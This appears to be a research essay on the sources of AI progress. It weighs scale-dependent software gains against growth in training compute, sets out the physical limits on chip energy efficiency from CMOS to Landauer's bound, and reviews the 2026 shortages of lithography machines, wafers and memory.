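The result may also not hold for large models. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses a ten-millionth of the compute of the first run above 10²⁶. A small model has little capacity, so learning from poor text leaves less room for good text. A large model has room for both, and a developer who filters heavily may have to train it on the same text dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, messier collection. Forethought's 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites evidence from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that filtering helps at small scale but that no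 filtering is best with enough compute. Patel and Han add that measuring work on model design by a compute multiplier undervalues it. Much of that work went into keeping very large runs stable, and developers could not have used the extra chips without it.

Their experiment also left out synthetic data. A developer can have an existing model write the specific training data a new one needs, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, instead of searching the web for it. Millidge gives Microsoft's Phi models as an example. As with distillation, the usual compute count for the new model leaves out the run that produced its teacher. Ho sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. If OpenAI built GPT-5 in a similar way, the compute for its final training run understates the total used to build it.

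Better data also costs money. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and Epoch AI puts the data-related costs of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. Some of that money goes to environments for reinforcement learning, the method behind most reasoning models. During this training, a model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to correct results. The model learns to write out intermediate steps, notice errors and try another approach before it answers.

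Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because it works by reinforcing successes. Millidge considers its recent success partly a data breakthrough, because pre-trained models had become good enough to earn some reward. Forethought cites several works in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and concludes that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, though no one has measured how the compute it saves changes with model size.

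Longer reasoning also shifts computation from training to use. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering does roughly twenty times as much arithmetic as one that writes 500. Forethought reported in November 2026 that some models keep improving as they use far more compute on a task than they did in training. A developer can get better answers from the same trained model, but needs more chips to serve the same number of users.

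### Improvements that grow with scale

At Ho's best guess of a tenfold software gain a year, the nearly six years between the models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold improvement. Their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Better data may explain part of the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers another explanation, that a few software changes save more compute as training runs grow.

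Hans Gundlach's team at MIT began with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the replacements made little difference. A newer activation function, the simple formula applied to numbers inside the network, made training 1.17 times as efficient, and a newer way of recording word order made it 1.44 times as efficient. Adam, now the standard rule for adjusting parameters, was 1.87 times as efficient as an older rule. These gains did not multiply. Judging by the separate tests, reverting four components together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.43, but it reduced it by a factor of 1.33. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in the Model T.

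The team then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token after another and that dominated language modelling until transformers arrived in 2017. It trained both at a range of sizes and measured the loss, a number that is lower when a model predicts text better. In each case the loss followed a curve of the form

> L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses. The exponent α determines how quickly extra compute helps. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

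Those exponents imply that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. At equal loss, the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute rises in proportion to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Epoch AI puts the measured advantage at 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the same curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP gives roughly 10,000-fold.

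The other scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Under Kaplan scaling, a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that both should grow about equally, roughly threefold each. The two rules give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but at the scale of Gundlach's calculation the newer one reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold.

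Gundlach's team estimates a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which it takes as the compute frontier of 2025. Switching to transformers under the old scaling rule contributes a factor of 846, and adopting the new rule contributes a further factor of nearly 10. Together, the two make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. All the other changes contribute a factor of about 2.5.

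Forethought calculates that if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the software gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and nearly all of it would have come from the original switch to transformers. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the measured software progress therefore depended on larger training runs.

The estimate's weak point is how far it extrapolates. The transformer runs stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷, so the calculation extends one curve by more than five orders of magnitude and the other by more than six. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. In a revised version, the team puts the gain up to 2023 at 3,360-fold, about half its earlier figure of 6,930. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP,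 gives a total between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. The direction of the result is better supported than its size, since the transformer's lead visibly widened within the range the team tested.

Measured software gains also depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with an unchanged design appears to gain 63% a year in software efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer. A steady historical trend could therefore come from a single past invention, the transformer, and a growing supply of chips.

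The paper may even understate how much software gains depend on scale. It puts the saving from mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a network's parameters for each token, at a constant twofold. Forethought cites two higher estimates, 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, and in both the saving grows with compute. Testing new ideas also takes large training runs. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

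This evidence mostly concerns how well models predict text. It doesn't measure the newer gains from reinforcement learning, and it covers data only through other people's estimates. Some models improved while training compute stayed nearly flat, and Ho considers better data a more likely explanation for this than software gains that depend on scale.

### Dividing the credit between compute and technique

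A different way to test the claim is to compare many finished models and ask how much of the difference between them compute explains. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this at MIT for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and fitted the equation

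> log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. The period term captures techniques that spread across the field, the developer term what one company does consistently better than others (the "secret sauce"), and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

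Across all 809 models, training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, developers explained 14–18%, and progress shared by the whole field explained only a few percent. Another 47% was specific to individual models. Among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small companies. The heavy use of synthetic data in Microsoft's Phi models may be part of the reason, since Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets and teacher models as developer technique.

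Compute mattered much more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to it. They also broke down the improvement between the top scorers in their first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and did the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
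|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and the growth in compute alone would have raised it by more than that. For the small models, the score rose slightly even though compute fell 50-fold. Shared progress and developer technique contributed about equally to making up for the lost compute. So software mainly reduced the compute needed for existing abilities, while extending those abilities depended mostly on more compute.

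The frontier result depends heavily on the compute figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on an outsider's estimates, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. This figure looks much too high. That much compute would cost about $5.5 billion, assuming each H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour, whereas Epoch AI roughly estimates that the model's pre-training cost $200 million. Epoch AI also lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP.

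At the same rental price, $200 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the rest of the equation unchanged, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 1.8, and the puzzling penalty of 1.3 for GPT-4.5 nearly disappears. Compute would still explain about 70% of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates for closed models, and compute remained the largest cause of frontier progress.

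A separate fit for the 61 larger models from major developers attributes more of the gains to software. In that fit, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, and the implied saving from shared progress is about 50-fold, compared with 7.5-fold in the full sample. The balance between software and compute at the frontier is therefore less certain than a range of 80–90% suggests.

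Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, and their data do not record how much compute such models use while answering, so the study can't settle what happened after these models appeared. Adding the ten excluded models, including OpenAI's o1, made frontier progress appear less dependent on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

### Compute outside the final training run

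The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 counts only each model's final training run, which is a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, so a $200 million run would be 4% of that. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest went to final training runs and serving users. Projections put research and training compute spending at about $9 billion in 2025, nearly double the 2024 figure, even though OpenAI's flagship model had a smaller final run that year. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

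Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Because each dollar also buys more computation over time, the amount of computation they buy is growing even faster.

These totals include inference, so they measure customer demand as well as research. They also overstate how fast the world's supply of chips is growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025, and its share had been smaller a year earlier. A laboratory can outgrow chip production for a while by taking capacity other companies would have used, but its share can't rise indefinitely.

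It is hard to tell whether final training runs are growing quickly again. There are no well-supported public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 series, so Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 remains unconfirmed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a current model that is "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5. This figure is one writer's guess, but if correct, it would be a large increase over the models of early 2025.

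From late 2024 into 2025, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better data improved the best models much faster than the size of their final training runs would suggest. This partly supports the claim that recent progress came mostly from algorithms, but the evidence doesn't show that progress had become independent of hardware. Developers found and applied those methods while buying far more compute for experiments and inference, and no one has shown how much they would have achieved with the chips they had in 2024.

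## How much more computation chips can do per joule

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has been rising by roughly 40% a year, but it cannot rise forever. The basic physical limit is about a million times current efficiency or more, while the limit for the kind of transistor these chips use is probably only a few hundred times current efficiency.

### Where the energy goes

A processor consists of billions of transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches, and the wires that connect them. In CMOS, the technology behind nearly all current processors, a transistor turns on or off when charge flows onto or off an electrode called the gate. Gates and wires both store charge, and each cycle of filling and emptying them turns some energy into heat:

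> energy per cycle = C × V²

Here C is the capacitance, which is larger for bigger gates and longer wires, and V is the supply voltage, about 0.7 volts in current chips. Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a 2014 finding that leakage made up less than 2% of a processor's energy use.

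They also collected typical figures for energy use in processors of the time. A 16-bit arithmetic operation took about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Moving one bit across the chip took 600 femtojoules, and fetching one bit from external memory took about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore took about 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic operation.

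Distance accounts for most of this energy use. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that in an older generation of chips, reading a 32-bit number took 5 picojoules (5,000 femtojoules) from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits, 50 from a large memory spread across the chip, and 640 from external memory. In a talk at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he explained that the large memory consists of many copies of the small one. The extra 45 picojoules therefore go into carrying the address out and the data back.

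Chips reduce the energy needed to move data by using each number many times. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes two billion operations but involves only three million numbers, including the results. If the chip moves each number to or from memory once, the movement takes about 120 femtojoules per operation, less than the arithmetic. When a model writes a reply for a single user, the chip reads each parameter it needs again for every token and uses it in only one multiplication and one addition, so fetching takes about 40,000 femtojoules per operation. Serving many users together reduces this energy, because the chip can apply each parameter to all their requests before fetching the next.

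Engineers disagree about whether computation or data movement uses more energy overall. At a 2024 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Efficiency Through Technology Advancement* (2025), Vivienne Sze of MIT argued that data movement dominates AI's energy use. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) agree in *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year research roadmap. Dally told the workshop that most of the energy goes to computation, and in his chart for an experimental Nvidia chip, arithmetic accounts for 47%. But the chart omits external memory, which takes the most energy to access. Both sides can be right about different tasks. A chip's rated FLOP per joule is its efficiency in the favourable case where its arithmetic circuits are always busy.

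### Why smaller transistors stopped saving so much power

Moore's law is the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, it was accompanied by a second trend, Dennard scaling. In lecture slides, the computer architect David Patterson defines Dennard scaling as power per transistor shrinking as fast as manufacturers add transistors, so the power used per square millimetre of silicon stays constant.

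If a manufacturer shrinks a transistor by a factor of 1.4 in every direction and lowers the voltage by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage by a factor of 2, so each switch takes 2.8 times less energy. The transistors also switch 1.4 times faster, so each uses half as much power. The chip can therefore do 2.8 times as much work on the same power without any improvement to its design.

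This stopped in the mid-2000s because the supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage. Below the threshold some current still leaks through, and it falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts at room temperature. A designer who lowers the supply voltage must also lower the threshold, or the transistor becomes slow. Lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts increases leakage up to tenfold. Ho and colleagues report that leakage rose from 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres. According to the magazine Asterisk, clock speeds have been flat since 2004. Manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead of making one core faster. A new transistor shape later cut leakage by orders of magnitude, but the 60-millivolt limit still applies.

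With the voltage fixed, the same shrink still doubles the number of transistors but reduces the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4, so the chip gets hotter if all the transistors run.

Recent generations have delivered even less than that. Between 2012 and 2024, Nvidia moved from a manufacturing process named "28 nanometre" to one named "4 nanometre". Dally says that the spacing between wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, and that work per joule rose about threefold. The process names suggest a sevenfold shrink. Shrinking threefold in both directions would fit at most nine times as many transistors into the same area. Over four changes of process, density therefore rose by at most 1.7-fold per change on average, and efficiency by about 1.3-fold.

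Density may soon rise even more slowly. A 2022 industry roadmap, which Ho and colleagues consider pessimistic, projected that the spacing between gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Manufacturers can also raise density by stacking transistors, which shortens wires but makes heat harder to remove. The cost per transistor, which was part of Moore's original observation, stopped falling in 2011, according to Asterisk.

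### Gains from shorter numbers

Most of the recent improvement in AI chips came from other sources. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 performs about 5,000 times as many operations per second as the company's best chip of 2012, a gain that *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) attributes to five causes.

| Cause | Gain in speed |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 times |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 times |
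| Smaller transistors | 3 times |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 times |
| Joining two pieces of silicon into one chip | 2 times |

Efficiency rose less than speed, by a factor of 1,250, because the newer chip also draws about four times as much power.

Short numbers save so much energy because they take far less work to multiply. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the number of digits in both leaves a quarter of the work. Dally's figures for older chips fit this well. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers took 3.1 picojoules, and multiplying two 8-bit ones took 0.2, about 16 times less. The energy used for addition and data movement shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits, so the gain on a complete chip is smaller. The B200's rated speed, for example, only doubles from 8 bits to 4.

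Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Nvidia's engineers needed ways to keep models accurate. In the company's NVFP4 format, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. The software also caps rare large values so that the available values lie closer together where most of the numbers are. Dally says this capping makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

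The gains from using fewer bits per number are running out. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. If each doubles a chip's speed, the chip will end up four times as fast. Larger instructions have even less left to offer. Fetching and decoding an instruction once took 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic it triggered, but one instruction now multiplies whole blocks of numbers, and the overhead is down to about 11% of the arithmetic's energy. Removing it completely would save about a tenth of the total.

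According to the National Academies, Dally called both methods "largely mined out" at the 2024 workshop. He was more hopeful in Singapore, where he expected formats of well under four bits and mentioned codes that use less than one bit per symbol on average. Moving data in such codes would take less energy, but a chip would still have to decode them before calculating. In his 2024 slides, he predicted a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from using better formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data, compared with a 1,250-fold gain over the previous 12 years.

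Shorter number formats are both hardware and software progress, because engineers have to build circuits for them and researchers have to find training methods that tolerate the rounding. FLOP counts ignore precision, so they count the extra speed as training compute. Suppose a developer halves the length of its numbers and gets twice the FLOP, but rounding errors waste a tenth of them. Training compute doubles, the software multiplier falls to 0.9, and effective compute rises 1.8-fold. Skipping multiplications by zero is also both hardware and software progress. Nvidia's highest rated speeds include the skipped multiplications, but to benefit, a developer has to retrain its model with two of every four parameters set to zero.

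### The measured trend

Any figure for FLOP per joule should therefore come with its number format. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a 16-bit figure of up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for Meta's MTIA chip, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100. The GB200 system uses the same generation of chip as the B200, at about 1,200 watts. Based on the rated speeds in Dally's slides, without counting skipped zeros, it reaches about 4.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 8 bits and 8.3 × 10¹² at 4 bits. At 16 bits it reaches about 2.1 × 10¹², assuming half the 8-bit speed, as on the H100. The GB200 at 4 bits is thus about six times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits, but only 1.5 times as efficient when both use 16 bits.

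The yearly rate also depends on what a study holds constant. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling every 2.7 years for graphics chips doing 32-bit arithmetic, or 29% a year. Dally's 1,250-fold gain over 12 years is 81% a year, or 36% without the 32-fold gain from shorter number formats. That is close to the 40% that Epoch AI still gave in 2026 for leading hardware. At 40% a year, efficiency would nearly double over the two years between the H100 and the B200. The actual gain at 16 bits was 1.5-fold, which is on the slow side, but one pair of chips is weak evidence of a slowdown.

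Company announcements need more caution. According to DataCenterNews, AMD's 2026 figure for progress in performance per watt combined measurements with modelled estimates where final data were unavailable.

### Landauer's limit

Ordinary computation must use some energy because it erases information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that resetting a bit of memory must release a minimum amount of heat, whatever the memory is made of.

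A single gas molecule in a box can illustrate the argument. The molecule is in the left half or the right half, and this represents a 0 or a 1. To erase the bit, one has to make sure that the molecule ends up on the left without knowing where it started. A piston can do this by slowly pushing in from the right until the volume has halved. The molecule resists with an average pressure of kT ÷ volume, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work from the full volume to half of it gives

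> minimum energy per erased bit = kT × ln 2

The temperature stays constant, so all this energy leaves as heat. A faster or less careful process needs more energy. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) stress in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that this limit applies to machines that reuse their memory. A machine with an endless supply of blank memory could avoid erasing anything, but blanking that memory also takes energy.

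Converting erased bits to FLOP requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) considers operations that take in two 8-bit numbers and produce one, which erases at least 8 bits. It rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, giving a ceiling of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. That is some 6.5 orders of magnitude above current hardware, which it puts at roughly 10¹³. The figure for current hardware is slightly high, since the GB200 comes near it at 8-bit precision only if operations skipped because of zeros are counted.

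Forethought calls its essay a rough research note. Its allowance for intermediate steps looks small. Ho and colleagues describe a standard 4-bit multiplier with 28 logic components. If each component discards about one bit, an operation erases 28 bits instead of 5. The same design has 120 components at 8 bits and 496 at 16. The table compares both assumptions with the GB200, with the gap in orders of magnitude in brackets.

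| Format | GB200 (FLOP per joule) | Ceiling with few erasures | Ceiling with a standard multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 8.3 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹⁹ (6.9) | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ (6.2) |
| 8-bit | 4.2 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ (6.9) | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ (5.8) |
| 16-bit | 2.1 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ (6.9) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (5.5) |

If the circuit erases few bits, halving the number of bits per number doubles both the ceiling and the chip's speed, so the gap stays the same. At 16 bits, the gap is more than an order of magnitude smaller for a standard multiplier than for a circuit that erases few bits. A chip twice as efficient as the GB200 would reduce every gap by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the choice of circuit matters much more than the choice of chip.

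No switch can work reliably this close to the limit. Heat makes electrons move at random, and in a simple model, a switch that uses energy E fails with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. At 40 kT per switch, roughly 60 would fail every second, while at 60 kT one would fail every three months. The safer figure is nearly 90 times Landauer's minimum, so the need for reliability alone removes about two of the six or so orders of magnitude, unless designers find a way to correct errors that uses little energy.

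### The limit of present transistor technology

Reliable transistors still need wires and control circuits. Ho and colleagues added these costs together to estimate how efficient CMOS chips could become:

> energy per operation = N × Q + N × c × L × V²

The left part is the energy used to switch transistors, and the right part is the energy used to charge wires. They assumed 4-bit arithmetic and gave each quantity a range.

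| Quantity | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| N, transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal multiplier has about 300, of which perhaps a tenth switch; control circuits can add a factor of ten |
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
| c, capacitance per metre of wire | 20 to 200 picofarads | The upper value has hardly changed since 2007 |
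| L, wire per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About 240 now; the low end assumes far smaller transistors |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Below this range, transistors barely distinguish on from off |

If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use a little over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from the ranges and found an average ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. They divided this by 16 to compare it with the H100's 16-bit figure, because multiplying numbers with four times as many bits takes 16 times the work. The result is 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so values within one standard deviation run from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

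The factor of 207 also depends on the number format. On real chips, doubling the length of the numbers has only halved the speed. Under that rule, the 4-bit ceiling should be divided by 4 instead of 16, which leaves a gain of about 840-fold over the H100. Comparing the ceiling directly with the GB200 at 4 bits gives about 560-fold. All these figures lie within the study's range of uncertainty and are thousands of times smaller than the gap to the Landauer ceiling with few erasures.

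According to Dally's slides, an Nvidia research chip performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half of its inputs are zero. This is about 11 times the GB200's figure and a fiftieth of the estimated ceiling. The chip's area is only 0.153 square millimetres, and the result is not a measurement of a full system with external memory.

The chip achieved its best efficiency at 0.46 volts, near the bottom of its operating range, where transistors switch slowly. Its clock speed ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz, so at the lowest speed it takes nearly 12 chips to do the work of one running at the highest. In 2023, an H100 sold for about $30,000, while Ho and colleagues put the electricity for five years of use at about $3,000. At those prices, buying 11 more chips would cost far more than the electricity it saved. Developers who cannot get more power at any price might accept some loss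 of speed, but much of the possible gain in efficiency will be impractical while chips are expensive or scarce.

Later writers have mostly reused the 2023 estimate or looked at shorter periods. Forethought adopts the 200-fold figure, so it does not independently support it. Dally predicts a tenfold gain from improvements he can foresee, but he is not estimating a physical limit. Chen and colleagues set a target of making AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient within ten years, through better models as well as better chips. If efficiency grew by 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

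### Other kinds of hardware

The CMOS estimate covers only digital chips that keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switch as heat. Alternatives to these chips range from working prototypes to ideas that are little more than theory.

Optical links are the closest to large-scale use. The energy needed to send a signal along a wire grows with the wire's length, but sending it as light through a fibre takes about the same energy at any distance. Ayar Labs, which makes such links, reported a 20-fold improvement in energy efficiency from experiments with optically connected processors, according to the National Academies. Better links alone could produce that gain only if the old ones had used at least 95% of the energy, so some of it probably came from the way Ayar Labs divided the work between processors. The company's speaker estimated in 2024 that manufacturers needed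 another two to three years before optical links could have a large effect.

Calculating with light is much less advanced. IBM researchers have built an optical switch that works 1,000 times faster than a transistor, but the channels that guide the light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide. Transistor features measure tens of nanometres, so far fewer optical switches fit on a chip. In 2023, Asterisk described all-optical computers as speculative.

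In-memory computing reduces data movement by calculating where the parameters are stored. One version uses memristors, components with adjustable resistance. A memristor's setting represents a parameter and the voltage across it represents an input. The current through it then gives their product, and joining several wires adds the products. Laboratories have made memristors about one nanometre across, but Asterisk considered the technology unproven. IBM has built a prototype chip with a brain-inspired approach to memory. Tamar Eilam of IBM told the 2024 workshop that it was extremely energy efficient but could run only smaller models. Sze listed manufacturing cost, faulty chips, cooling and the difficulty of scaling up among the obstacles to reducing data movement. In-memory computing should help most when a chip generates text for a few users at a time, because fetching parameters then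 takes far more energy than arithmetic.

Brain-like hardware is appealing because the human brain runs on about 20 watts. But the brain's advantage over chips per operation may be modest. Forethought puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. This is six times the GB200's 4-bit figure and about half the figure for Nvidia's research chip. Estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, but if this one is roughly right, people learn on so little energy mainly because they need fewer operations. Copying the brain's circuits would then help less than finding out how it learns with so little computation.

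Of these approaches, only reversible computing could in principle beat Landauer's limit. An ordinary logic gate turns two input bits into one output bit, so the inputs are lost. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. For example, it can leave one bit unchanged and replace the other with a record of whether the two were different. Doing this twice restores the original bits, so the gate erases nothing. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that such gates could copy information into blank memory with arbitrarily little heat, provided that they run slowly enough and the energy needed to prepare the blank memory isn't counted.

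A practical reversible computer would charge each transistor gradually and recover the charge afterwards. Ho and colleagues left this approach out of their estimate because keeping signals in step would require substantial changes to device design, which they describe as very challenging in CMOS. Slow charging would also mean that each chip performs fewer operations per second, so a reversible computer might need far more chips to do the same work in the same time.

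## Manufacturing enough chips and memory

A more efficient chip does more computation per joule, but the world's computing capacity also depends on how many chips manufacturers can produce, and in late 2026 they can't produce enough. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on a November earnings call that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). SK Hynix, one of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), expects the memory shortage to last until 2030.

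ASML's machines print the finest circuits on both memory chips and TSMC's processors. Once the chips are packaged, assemblers such as Foxconn build them into servers. Epoch AI points out that output grows only as fast as the slowest step.

### Lithography machines

Manufacturers build chips in layers on wafers, silicon discs 300 millimetres across. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then remove or add material. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines. It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

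Processor and memory makers compete for ASML's output. Memory makers accounted for 46% of its equipment sales that quarter, and the company expects its sales to them to grow by about 75% over 2026.

ASML planned to raise its production capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. Together, the increases would put capacity 69% above its 2026 level. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, now expects these increases to fall short of demand in both years and is looking for ways to add more capacity in 2028. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

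A shortage of new machines slows the growth of chip production but doesn't cut production, because the machines already in factories keep running. ASML also sells upgrades that let older machines process more wafers, and it earned more than it expected from them in the third quarter.

### Processor wafers

TSMC's only competitors in the most advanced processors are Samsung and Intel, and both are well behind. The main shortage is of wafers made with the process TSMC calls 3-nanometre. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. The estimate covers AI processors, the ordinary processors that work beside them and the networking chips that connect them. It comes from a model built by SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, not from TSMC.

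TSMC's accounts are consistent with the estimate but can't confirm it. High-performance computing brought in 68% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. But high-performance computing includes more than AI, and TSMC doesn't break down that category's revenue by process.

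Phones and personal computers used most 3-nanometre wafers until 2026. Then Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips to the 3-nanometre process at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues think TSMC was unprepared. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

TSMC can't respond just by ordering more machines, because it has nowhere to put them. Chips have to be made in cleanrooms, large halls with filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. Even a finished building takes time to equip. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona factory by October 2026 and is now installing equipment, but it doesn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027.

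In the meantime, TSMC is getting as much output as it can from its existing factories. Chiam and colleagues expected its 3-nanometre lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, with some production steps moved to other plants. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, according to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, and has nearly 20 factories under construction worldwide.

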